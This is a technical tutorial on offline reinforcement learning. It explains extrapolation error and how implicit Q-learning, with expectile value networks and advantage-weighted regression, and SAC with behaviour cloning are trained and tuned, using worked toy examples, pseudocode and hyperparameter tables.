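# Implicit Q-learning and SAC with behaviour cloning: training, checking and using two offline reinforcement learning baselines

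## Why the values of actions missing from the data go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, observes what has changed, and adjusts its behaviour over many rounds to collect more reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot act while it learns. It must learn to make better decisions using only a fixed log of decisions made by someone or something else, such as a hospital's treatment records or the telemetry of an older controller. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the practical reasons for this approach. Trial and error is dangerous on patients or in traffic and expensive on robots, and useful records often exist already.

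Ordinary reinforcement learning, when run on a fixed log, tends to assign high values to actions that nobody tried and then build a policy around them. Two fairly simple algorithms that address this fault often serve as baselines. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns the values of actions without evaluating any that are missing from the log. SAC+BC starts from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm designed for learning by trial and error, and adds a behaviour-cloning (BC) term, a penalty that pulls the policy's actions towards the recorded ones.

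### States, actions and a fixed log

In one example task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards. Its state, s, is the list of joint angles and speeds at one moment. An action, a, is a set of motor torques, and the reward, r, is a number the robot receives after each action, higher when it moves forwards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. A policy, π, gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ].

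Most modern methods train two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic, or Q-function, estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The actor is the policy itself. Offline, both networks learn from a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the state that followed. The behaviour policy is whatever produced those transitions. It may be a person, an old program or a mixture of several, and often nobody knows exactly which.

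The critic learns from a simple consistency condition. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing to do next, so Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this type, trains Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. With continuous actions, such as torques, nobody can search every a′, so actor-critic methods like SAC use an action from the actor instead. Since training also pushes the actor towards whatever the critic rates highest, the effect is close to the same maximum.

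The target serves as the label, as in ordinary regression, but it contains another of the critic's estimates, so the critic is trained by bootstrapping. The log supplies r, s′ and the pair (s, a) to which the target belongs, but not the next action a′. As Levine and colleagues point out, training evaluates the critic only at states in the dataset, but constantly at actions outside it.

Unfamiliar states cause trouble only after training, when the policy runs and drifts into situations the log never covered. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case result for pure imitation. A policy trained on perfect action labels, with error rate ε on the recorded states, can make a number of mistakes proportional to εH² over an episode of H steps. If the learner can collect labels in the states it actually reaches, the number is proportional to εH instead. At a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is 100 mistakes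 against 1, leaving constants aside. No choice of target for the critic removes this risk. Unfamiliar actions, by contrast, cause damage during training, and a better algorithm can prevent much of it.

### The maximum lands on the errors

Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average, but the larger of the two is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. Taking the maximum therefore produces an overestimate even though the errors average to zero, and the overestimate grows with the number of actions.

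Missing data make the errors larger. In an invented dataset, for example, one next state s′ has three recorded actions. Actions can take any value between −1 and 1, and the critic, Q(s′, a) = 5 + a, is a straight line that fits the recorded values perfectly.

| Action at s′ | In the dataset? | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | yes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | yes | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | yes | 5.5 | 5.5 |
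| 1 | no | 0 | 6 |

The line keeps rising beyond the last recorded point, so its maximum is an estimate of 6 at a = 1. Suppose the robot falls over when it takes that action, so the action's true value is 0. For a transition into s′ with no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, the greedy target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The best recorded action supports a target of only 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, which is 0.45 lower. But a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will take a = 1 in s′ and earn 0, so the target overestimates that policy's return by 5.4.

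The training statistics don't show this mistake, because the critic's error on the recorded actions is exactly zero. The three records would be the same if a = 1 really were worth 6.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and traced it to several related causes. The simplest is missing data, as at a = 1. The second is that when outcomes are partly random, a finite log misrepresents how likely each outcome is after an action. The third is that training gives most weight to actions that are common in the log, which may be rare under the new policy, so even actions with some data can have poor estimates.

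The estimated value of a missing action can be too low or too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a small engine-maintenance problem in which the log contains no replacements of high-mileage engines. The correct value of replacing one is 4.31, and an offline method that fits a table of values to the log leaves it at 0. This underestimate makes the policy pass over a good action, but the maximum over actions passes over it too, so the error does not inflate any other estimate. Overestimates dominate the literature because the maximum selects them, which inflates other estimates.

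### How one error reaches other states

The inflated 5.4 now serves as a label for an earlier action, and the estimate for that action enters the target for the action before it. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the process as an inequality. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the distance between the critic's estimate after k rounds of training and the true optimal value, and let δₖ(s, a) be the new error that round k introduces because the critic does not match its own target. Then

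ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)],

with the maximum over a′ and the average over possible next states. Old errors shrink by the factor γ at each step back, and new ones join them. If no new error ever exceeded some number d, the total could not exceed d / (1 − γ), which is ten times d at γ = 0.9 and a hundred times d at γ = 0.99. That is already a lot. The trouble is that d has no ceiling on actions missing from the data, because training never directly reduces the error there.

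A small change to the invented dataset makes the estimates grow without limit. Action 0.5 now gives a reward of 0.55 and leads back to the same state, while the other two recorded actions end the episode with rewards of 4.5 and 5. Repeating 0.5 forever is still worth 0.55 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.5, but its first greedy target uses the line's value of 6 at a = 1, which gives 0.55 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.95. Refitting the straight line by least squares to 4.5, 5 and 5.95 raises its value at a = 1, so the next target is 6.49, and the one after that is 7.14. The target is about 17 after ten rounds and about 90 after twenty.

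Each unit added at a = 0.5 raises the far end of the line by 4/3. Discounting by 0.9 reduces that increase to 0.9 × 4/3 = 1.2, which is still more than 1, so errors grow by a fifth each round. If the maximum had covered only the three recorded actions, the target would have stayed at 5.5.

### What trial and error would repair

An agent that could still act would take a = 1 in the original example, receive 0, and add that result to its data. The least-squares line through all four points is 4.4 − 2.6a, so the estimate at a = 1 drops from 6 to 1.8. A straight line can't fit all four points exactly, and its maximum is now 7 at a = −1, so the agent would try that action next. This kind of correction is slow and sometimes clumsy, but each overestimate leads the agent to try the action and observe its actual result. Fujimoto and colleagues note that optimism about untried actions can even help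 an online learner, because it drives exploration. Offline, the policy never carries out the action during training, so the estimate stays at 6.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters by training DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on data that other agents had collected with a one-legged hopping robot. In the first experiment, the data was everything a DDPG agent had experienced over a million steps, with heavy random noise added to its actions for broad coverage. In the second, it was a million transitions from a trained expert. In the third, two DDPG agents trained side by side on the same data, but only one of them acted and so produced that data. In all three experiments, the agent that did not collect the data did markedly worse than the policy that did, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.

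The side-by-side experiment is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions, so neither weak data nor a weak method can explain the gap between them. The difference was that only one agent's mistaken preferences led to new records of the actions it wrongly preferred. Training on the expert log failed for a related reason. It soon moved the policy towards actions the expert never took, so the log had no records that could correct the critic's values for them.

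SAC, the starting point of SAC+BC, has the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues trained it on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The actual returns were negative while the critic's estimates were enormous and positive, and a larger dataset did not close the gap. Levine and colleagues, who reprint these runs, call the pattern "unlearning" because the return first improves and then falls sharply during training. The failure of more data to help is evidence against overfitting, which looks similar but should fade as the dataset grows.

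Rawat recently showed the same failure in a pricing problem, using a simulated shop that sells 30 perishable items over 20 periods and chooses among ten prices. Fitted Q-iteration, which applies the target above to a fixed log with no protection, earned 24.7% of the best possible return. Three protected methods, including a variant of IQL, reached about 92%, and plain imitation of the log reached 96.8%. A practitioner should expect a smaller gap, because Rawat isolated the failure by leaving out the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that steadies the targets. The policy behind the log was also close to optimal, which helped imitation score well. But fitted Q-iteration still earned between 17% and 27% of the optimum when the log covered prices much more evenly.

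Unprotected methods can sometimes succeed. Levine and colleagues cite a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the robot improved it considerably. They also observe that a standard actor-critic method can do very well if the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random, because the data then covers the whole range of actions. Whether unprotected methods work depends on this coverage, which needs a more careful definition than "present in the log".

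### Unrecorded is not the same as unsupported

An action is out-of-sample if the dataset does not record it for a given state. It is out-of-distribution if the behaviour policy would almost never take it in that state, so that no nearby data constrain its value. Suppose the behaviour policy in the invented example picks actions between −0.5 and 0.5. Then a = 0.25 is out-of-sample but not out-of-distribution. The dataset has actions on both sides of it, so 5.25 is a sensible guess at its value. The action a = 1 is both out-of-sample and out-of-distribution, because it lies well outside the policy's range.

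An actor that outputs continuous actions, such as torques to several decimal places, will almost never repeat a recorded action exactly, so nearly everything it proposes is out-of-sample. In practice, a rule against evaluating out-of-sample actions is therefore much stricter than a rule against evaluating out-of-distribution ones. Kumar and colleagues formalise the looser rule with a threshold ε, allowing the learned policy to use an action only if the behaviour policy's density for it is above ε. The learned policy can concentrate on the best of these allowed actions without limit. If it also had to match the behaviour policy's probabilities, it would have to act near-randomly when the data came from near-random behaviour. The threshold is hard to apply because the behaviour policy is usually unknown and has to be estimated from the same data.

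An out-of-distribution action may also be a good one. The true value at a = 1 could have been 10. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to exploit this by sorting such actions into beneficial and detrimental ones. In a check on 10,000 states from the dataset, the actions it labelled beneficial had clearly higher critic estimates than those it labelled detrimental. This shows that the labels agree with the critic, but by itself it is weak evidence that the beneficial actions would lead to higher returns, because the critic's estimates may be wrong.

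### Three remedies, and the case of costs

Most offline methods use behaviour constraint, conservatism or in-sample learning to keep errors in the values of unseen actions a′ out of the target (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*).

- A behaviour constraint keeps the policy near the recorded actions, so that it rarely proposes a = 1 in the first place; the behaviour-cloning term in SAC+BC is a constraint of this type.
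- Conservatism lowers the critic's estimates for unseen actions, ideally pushing the 6 at a = 1 below the 5.5 that the data support.
- In-sample learning builds targets from recorded actions alone, and IQL does so with expectile regression, a lopsided average that leans towards the best of the recorded values.

All three involve a trade-off. Kumar and colleagues prove a bound on the final policy's shortfall. One term in the bound grows as the policy is allowed to choose actions further from the data, and another grows as the constraint rules out better policies. For example, if a = 1 is worth 10 but is missing from the log, a method that only chooses logged actions cannot discover this.

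Some tasks attach a second number to every step, a cost c, such as 1 each time a vehicle leaves its lane and 0 otherwise. The aim is then to maximise the expected return, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ κ, where the second sum runs over a whole episode and the cost limit κ is the largest total that the policy may incur in expectation. A cost critic, trained on costs in place of rewards, can estimate how much cost an action will lead to. The policy favours actions with low estimated cost, so the dangerous error is underestimation, whereas with rewards it is overestimation. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) also deals with quantities to minimise, and describes offline extrapolation error as values that are systematically too low. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that methods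 which reuse old data underestimate cost significantly and break the limit as a result. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated cost as a key cause of violations. The last two papers studied agents that could still collect new data. An offline learner cannot use new data to discover the error, so its policy can exceed κ in use while its estimated cost remains well below κ.

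## Training implicit Q-learning

IQL's targets exclude estimates for unrecorded actions, such as the 6 at a = 1 in the invented dataset. A separate step then uses the learned values to train a policy that imitates the better recorded actions more strongly than the worse ones.

### The starting point: SARSA

IQL modifies an older algorithm called SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Where the Q-learning target has a maximum over every possible next action, SARSA uses the action a′ that the log recorded next. Its loss is

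L(Q) = E[(r + γ Q̂(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²],

where the average runs over the dataset and Q̂ is the target network. Both action values in this formula belong to recorded actions, so a wild estimate at a = 1 can't get into a target.

The drawback is that squared error fits an average. If the log contains several actions at s′, the critic learns their average value, which is the value of continuing with the behaviour policy. In the invented dataset, the three recorded actions have values of 4.5, 5 and 5.5. If they are equally common, SARSA values the state at 5 and uses a target of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, although the best recorded action would give 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95.

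A policy can still improve on the logged behaviour by choosing actions that these values rate highly. Researchers call this one-step improvement, because it assumes one better choice followed by a return to the old behaviour. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) describes it as a surprisingly strong baseline. It fails when a task requires several good choices in a row.

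In the looping version of the dataset, action 0.5 gives a reward of 0.55 and leads back to the same state, so repeating it forever is worth 5.5. But SARSA values the action as if the behaviour policy takes over after one step, and that policy ends the episode two times out of three. The state's value V then satisfies V = (4.5 + 5 + 0.55 + 0.9V) / 3, which gives 4.79, so the value of action 0.5 is 0.55 + 0.9 × 4.79 = 4.86. Action 0 is worth 5, so the one-step policy wrongly picks it. More data would not help, because 4.86 is the correct value under the behaviour policy.

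### Expectiles

IQL needs something closer to the maximum of the recorded values, and it gets there by changing the loss. For an error u, the expectile loss is

L_τ(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u²,

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Positive errors therefore have weight τ and negative errors have weight 1 − τ. The τ-expectile of a random quantity X is the number m that minimises the average of L_τ(X − m). At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal and m is the ordinary mean. At τ = 0.9, a value one unit above m pulls it up nine times as hard as a value one unit below pulls it down.

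Setting the derivative to zero gives a balance between the two sides:

τ × (average amount by which X exceeds m) = (1 − τ) × (average amount by which X falls short of m).

For the toy values at τ = 0.7, only 5.5 lies above m, so m satisfies 0.7(5.5 − m) = 0.3[(m − 4.5) + (m − 5)]. This simplifies to 1.3m = 6.7, so m ≈ 5.15. The same calculation gives 5.36 at τ = 0.9 and 5.49 at τ = 0.99, and m approaches 5.5 as τ approaches 1.

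An expectile is a weighted average of its input values, so it can never exceed the largest of them. The expectile of the three recorded values therefore stays at or below 5.5 without any penalty or density estimate, no matter how high the critic's line rises beyond the last recorded point.

Unlike an expectile, a quantile depends only on the order of the values and ignores the distances between them, so on three equally common values it jumps from 5 at the 0.6-quantile to 5.5 at the 0.7-quantile. Kostrikov and colleagues note that quantiles would also give a workable algorithm, but they found expectiles somewhat better. Expectiles also need only a tiny change to an ordinary squared-error loss.

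### Why there is a separate value network

Kostrikov and colleagues considered and rejected applying the expectile loss directly to the SARSA error, r + γQ̂(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), because the target varies for two reasons. The behaviour policy may have chosen a good or bad action at s′, and the environment may have produced a fortunate or unfortunate s′. A high expectile doesn't separate the two, so it raises Q(s, a) for lucky transitions as well as for good actions.

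Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 4. The first action's average reward is 1, but its 0.9-expectile is 5, because 0.9 × 0.1 × (10 − 5) equals 0.1 × 0.9 × 5. An algorithm that takes expectiles over the whole target would therefore rank the first action above the second, and at τ = 0.99 it would estimate the first action's value at about 9.2.

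IQL separates the two sources of variation by training a second kind of network, V(s), which estimates the value of a state. V learns with the expectile loss, and only the choice of action varies inside it:

L(V) = E[L_τ(Q̂(s, a) − V(s))].

The critic learns with ordinary squared error towards a target built from V:

L(Q) = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²].

Minimizing squared error averages over the possible next states, so the critic's estimate is 1 for the gamble and 4 for the safe action. If the two actions are equally common, V at τ = 0.9 is 3.7, just under the value of the better action. Both losses use only actions from the log, and neither contains a policy.

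Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what goes wrong without the separation. They train a single V towards r + γV(s′) with the expectile loss. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the best reward plus the discounted value of the best next state that could follow, as if every random event turned out well. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible next state, so this overestimate disappears and the single network converges to the right values. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) makes the same distinction, using one network for deterministic environments and adding a V where transitions are random.

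The simpler version is therefore a reasonable choice for some simulators, and it has a practical advantage in robotics. *ROVE* (2026) trains a humanoid robot on recordings from sources that describe actions differently, which makes a critic over states and actions hard to define, so it uses only a state-value network with an expectile loss. This was competitive with IQL on AntMaze, a set of simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. That result doesn't show whether V alone would be enough in a noisier environment, where the gamble above would cause problems.

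*Learning While Deploying* (2026), which trains a fleet of robots, keeps the two losses and still bootstraps from an optimistic state value. Instead of estimating a single expectile, it models the whole distribution of values and takes a quantile of it.

With both losses, we can solve for V exactly on the looping dataset for different values of τ. V is now the expectile of 4.5, 5 and 0.55 + 0.9V.

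| τ | V in the original dataset | V in the looping dataset | Looping estimate for a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
| 0.7 | 5.15 | 4.89 | 4.95 |
| 0.9 | 5.36 | 5.00 | 5.05 |
| 0.99 | 5.49 | 5.37 | 5.39 |
| approaching 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |

The estimates no longer grow without limit, as they did under the greedy target, but they are now too low. The shortfall is larger in the looping version because each pass discounts and averages a value that is already too low. It can also make the critic rank the two actions incorrectly. Action 0 is worth 5, so the ranking is correct only if τ is above 0.8. At 0.7, even a perfectly trained IQL critic gives the wrong action the higher value.

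### What happens as τ approaches 1

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that the shortfall disappears in the limit. Let V_τ and Q_τ be the exact solutions of the two losses, so that V_τ(s) is the τ-expectile of Q_τ(s, a) over the behaviour policy's actions, and Q_τ(s, a) is the reward plus γ times the average of V_τ(s′). Then, as τ approaches 1,

V_τ(s) → max Q*(s, a), taken over actions with π_β(a | s) > 0.

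Here π_β is the behaviour policy, and Q* is the best value that any policy can reach using only actions that the behaviour policy might take. Implicit Q-learning gets its name from this result, because the algorithm approaches Q-learning restricted to the data's support without computing a maximum.

The proof begins with one bounded random variable X whose largest possible value is x*. Its expectile m rises with τ but cannot exceed x*. By the balance condition, the average amount by which X exceeds m equals (1 − τ)/τ times the average shortfall. The shortfall is bounded, so the average excess shrinks to zero as τ approaches 1. The probability that X exceeds m by any fixed amount must then also go to zero, which is only possible if m approaches x*.

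The argument then extends to many steps. Replacing a lower τ with a higher one at the first step can only raise V. The same is true at each later step, so V_τ increases with τ at every state. V_τ also can't exceed the restricted optimum, because a weighted average never exceeds a maximum, so it converges as τ increases.

It remains to show that V_τ converges to the ceiling itself. As τ approaches 1, the expectile becomes a maximum, so the limiting values satisfy the optimality equation for the restricted problem. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, because applying it shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its size. Chen and colleagues write out this last step in full for their single-network version.

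The theorem requires some strong assumptions. Values must be bounded, which bounded rewards and γ < 1 guarantee. The networks must be able to represent any function, and training must find the exact minimum. The averages must be taken over the true behaviour policy and the true transitions, which amounts to having unlimited data.

The last assumption matters in practice because many behaviour policies add Gaussian noise to their actions, which gives every action positive density and so puts it in the policy's support. For such a policy, the theorem's restriction excludes no actions, and the restricted optimum is the same as the ordinary one. This is harmless with unlimited data, because even a = 1 would eventually appear in the log with its true value of 0. A finite log may not contain a = 1, and the theorem does not cover that case.

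Nobody trains at τ = 1 either. *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that at ordinary settings V is the average of the critic's values under a reweighted behaviour policy, in which actions valued above V get weight τ and the others get weight 1 − τ. In the toy dataset at τ = 0.7, this policy takes action 0.5 with probability 0.7/1.3, or 54%, and each of the other two with probability 23%. The average value under those probabilities is 5.15, which equals V. So IQL at τ = 0.7 evaluates a policy that is only moderately better than the one that produced the log.

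The reweighting also shows why rare good actions are hard to capture. Suppose one action in a hundred leads to success and all the others have the same lower value. The 0.9-expectile is only 8% of the way from the lower value to the higher one, and even the 0.99-expectile is only halfway.

### One recorded action per state

So far each state has had three recorded actions to average over. Real logs of continuous control, such as the hopping robot's, almost never contain exactly the same state twice. Nearly every state therefore has only one recorded action, and the expectile of a single number is that number, whatever τ is.

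A V network flexible enough to fit every record separately would therefore learn V(s) = Q̂(s, a) for each recorded pair. The critic's target r + γV(s′) would become r + γQ̂(s′, a′), which is the SARSA target. Each recorded action's value would equal its state's value, so the policy step, which depends on the difference between them, would copy every recorded action equally, reducing IQL to plain imitation.

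The smoothness of the network prevents this. Similar states get similar values, so V effectively takes its expectile over the actions recorded in a neighbourhood of states. Kostrikov and colleagues likewise describe the method as using the network's generalisation to estimate the value of the best available action. The theorem assumes both unlimited flexibility and unlimited data, but with a finite log, that much flexibility would make τ irrelevant.

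Generalisation can also make IQL undervalue an action. Two neighbouring records may have different values because one robot was standing slightly more upright, rather than because of the actions taken. If V does not distinguish the two states, it leans towards the value of the better one, and the action in the worse state then looks like a poor choice. The size of the V network and the length of training can therefore alter IQL's behaviour much as τ does, although people usually leave them at their defaults.

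The critic has a similar problem with luck. Squared error averages out lucky transitions only when the dataset records several outcomes for the same state and action, and *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a dataset contains just one next state for each recorded state-action pair. If the gamble appears once in the log and happened to yield 10, a critic that fits the record exactly will value it at 10. That paper uses a different algorithm, which adds small random shifts to the recorded next state and trains on values from the region around it. Standard IQL doesn't do this and relies on the critic's smoothness.

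### From values to a policy

The trained networks can score a recorded action, but they don't choose one. Searching for the action with the highest critic value would bring back the estimate of 6 at a = 1. IQL uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR) instead, which imitates recorded actions with weights that depend on how good they were. The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − V(s), and the policy minimises

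L(π) = −E[exp(β A(s, a)) log π(a | s)].

Ordinary behaviour cloning also increases the last factor, log π(a | s), but it weights all records equally. Implicit Q-learning gives much more weight to records with a high advantage.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives the exponential weight from a constrained problem: maximise the expected advantage over the behaviour policy μ, subject to a limit on the KL divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier gives a policy proportional to μ(a | s) exp(A / β). A neural network can't represent that policy exactly, so the final step fits the network to it by minimising the KL divergence between them, which gives the weighted imitation loss. In the exact solution, an action with μ(a | s) = 0 keeps probability zero,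 however high the critic's estimate.

Peng and colleagues divide the advantage by β, while IQL multiplies by it. IQL's β = 3 therefore corresponds to a temperature of 1/3 in the earlier notation, and a larger β in IQL makes the policy greedier. The AWR derivation also fits IQL only loosely. In the original AWR, the advantage compares an action with the behaviour policy's average value, estimated from the returns in the data. IQL compares the action with an expectile, using a critic that estimates returns when later actions are better than the behaviour policy's average.

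In the toy dataset at τ = 0.7, the three advantages are −0.65, −0.15 and 0.35. With β = 3, their exponential weights are 0.14, 0.63 and 2.82, which normalize to about 0.04, 0.18 and 0.79. A Gaussian policy fitted with these weights has its mean at the weighted average of the recorded actions, about 0.37.

| β | Weight of −0.5 | Weight of 0 | Weight of 0.5 | Mean action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
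| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

At β = 0 the policy copies the log, and at β = 10 it follows the best record almost exclusively. Within a single state, V cancels out of the scaled weights, so the table would look the same for any τ. V does affect training across different states, because the algorithm uses the unscaled exponentials, so a state whose recorded action was much better than expected has more influence on the shared network. τ also affects the critic's values wherever there are several steps to look ahead, as in the looping dataset.

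Peng and colleagues found that the exponential occasionally produced a weight so large that it could make the gradients explode, so they capped the weights. IQL caps them at 100. The exponential reaches 100 when βA is about 4.6, which is an advantage of 1.54 at β = 3 and only 0.46 at β = 10. All records above that threshold get the same weight, so when β is high and advantages are large, the weights distinguish much less between good actions and excellent ones.

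The policy that AWR produces also differs from the one that V evaluates. In the toy example, the policy implied by V at τ = 0.7 takes action 0.5 with probability 54%, while AWR at β = 3 gives that action 79% of the weight. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues note that the implied policy can have several separate peaks, which a single Gaussian can't reproduce. In their two-dimensional test problem with three clusters of actions, the Gaussian fitted by AWR was a poor match at every temperature they plotted. The critic can't adjust to this mismatch because its training doesn't use the AWR policy.

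If there are only a few possible actions, a programmer can skip AWR. In the pricing problem, Rawat picks the price with the highest critic value, which removes β. But this search includes prices that the log may not contain for that situation, so skipping AWR loses some of its protection.

### The full algorithm

In practice, IQL trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates to counter overestimation from noise. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which builds on IQL, takes this minimum over the target copies in both the V loss and the advantage. Here is one way to write the complete training loop, where `done` is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise.

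```
initialise V, policy π, critics Q1 and Q2
copy Q1 and Q2 into target networks T1 and T2

for each gradient step:
    draw a batch of (s, a, r, s′, done) from the dataset

    q = min(T1(s, a), T2(s, a))
    u = q − V(s)
    update V to reduce the mean of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

    w = min(exp(β · (q − V(s))), 100)
    update π to reduce the mean of −w · log π(a | s)

    y = r + γ · (1 − done) · V(s′)
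    update Q1 and Q2 to reduce the mean of
        (Q1(s, a) − y)² + (Q2(s, a) − y)²

    T1 = 0.995 · T1 + 0.005 · Q1
    T2 = 0.995 · T2 + 0.005 · Q2
```

The quantities q, w and y are constants in the updates that use them, so the V update changes only V and the policy update changes only π. If gradients flowed from the policy loss into V through w, they would distort the values.

The minus sign in the policy update is worth checking in any new implementation. Kostrikov and colleagues print the policy objective without it but describe a descent step, so code that follows their formulas literally would make the best recorded actions less likely. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss with the correct sign.

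The original settings depend on the type of task. In the locomotion tasks, simulated robots run or hop forwards. The last row covers tasks with a robot arm in a kitchen and tasks with a many-jointed robotic hand.

| Tasks | τ | β | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 0.7 | 3 | rescaled rewards |
| AntMaze | 0.9 | 10 | 1 subtracted from every reward |
| Kitchen and hand manipulation | 0.7 | 0.5 | dropout of 0.1 in the policy network |

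The remaining choices are the same throughout. Each network has two hidden layers of 256 units with ReLU activations. The optimiser is Adam with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the policy's rate falls along a cosine curve during training. The policy is a Gaussian whose learned spread is the same in every state. Kostrikov and colleagues report a million updates in under 20 minutes on one GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016, so even a student project can do several runs per setting.

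### Choosing τ

A high τ is easiest to justify when the log contains the pieces of a good solution but hardly any complete ones. The policy then has to join parts of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching, and value has to propagate back from the goal through many states where the behaviour policy usually took a different action from the one that leads there.

Kostrikov and colleagues built a small example of this, a U-shaped maze with one start and one goal. The agent receives a reward of 10 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. One time in four, it lands in a random state regardless of its action. The dataset has 1 optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of uniformly random moves, and γ is 0.9. They compared one-step improvement on the behaviour policy's values with IQL at τ = 0.95. The one-step values decreased much too fast with distance from the goal, and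 the resulting policy was highly suboptimal. IQL's values were close to the optimal ones, and its policy was much better.

A simplified corridor shows why the values fade. Suppose the logged actions move left or right with equal probability, there are no random jumps, and γ is again 0.9. With each cell of distance from the goal, value shrinks by a factor of 0.9 under the optimal policy and 0.63 under the random policy. After ten cells, the optimal value has fallen to 35% and the random policy's value to less than 1%. Under the random policy, cells nearer the goal still have higher values, but far from the goal the differences are so small that slight errors in the estimates can reverse them. With expectiles, the factor is 0.80 at τ = 0.7 and 0.89 at τ = 0.95, which leaves 11% and 31% after ten cells.

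The two-network design also matters in this maze, because the random jumps produce the lucky transitions that a single expectile would reward. However, the maze is tiny, has a short horizon and was designed to show the difference between the two methods. On AntMaze, where the larger mazes offer few or no near-optimal trajectories, Kostrikov and colleagues found that a larger τ was again crucial.

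A high τ brings back most of the overestimation that comes from picking the largest of several noisy estimates. In the earlier example of two worthless actions with estimates of +1 or −1, the maximum averaged 0.5. The expectile of the same two estimates averages τ − 0.5, which is 0.2 at τ = 0.7 and 0.4 at τ = 0.9. The critic trains directly on recorded actions, so its errors there tend to be far smaller than extrapolation errors, but they still enter the next target. A high τ also makes optimisation harder, because at τ = 0.99 a few records with high estimates outweigh nearly all the others.

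When the logs contain many good complete trajectories, there is little reason to accept these drawbacks, because SARSA-like values are already adequate. This is consistent with the lower setting for locomotion. Chen and colleagues likewise got their best results with τ between 0.6 and 0.8, but they use V inside a different algorithm. Their V is also the single-network version, which is an additional reason to avoid high τ.

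The training loss doesn't help in choosing τ, because changing τ changes the loss function. A lower V loss at one setting doesn't mean the value estimates are better than at another. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) calls tuning τ a key challenge when there is no environment to test in, because the best τ depends on both the task and the dataset. A reasonable starting point is 0.7 for data with many successful episodes and 0.9 for data that needs stitching.

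### Implementation choices and their cost

IQL has few components, but its results depend heavily on implementation details that its equations leave out. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) started from the official implementation and changed one choice at a time. They measured the total score on nine locomotion datasets at the end of training, over three random seeds. The official configuration scored highest, and five of the changes each lowered the total of roughly 700 by more than 100 points.

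| Change to the official configuration | Loss in total score |
|---|---|
| No reward rescaling | 17.2% |
| Policy trained after the value networks instead of alongside them | 16.3% |
| Higher τ | 16.2% |
| Different form of the policy's Gaussian | 14.6% |
| Policy learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 14.4% |

Reward rescaling matters because AWR puts the advantage into an exponential. If every reward is ten times smaller, so is every advantage, and β = 3 behaves like β = 0.3. In the toy dataset, that would move the mean action from 0.37 to 0.05, close to simply copying the logged actions. The value losses aren't sensitive in this way, because multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the ideal values by the same constant.

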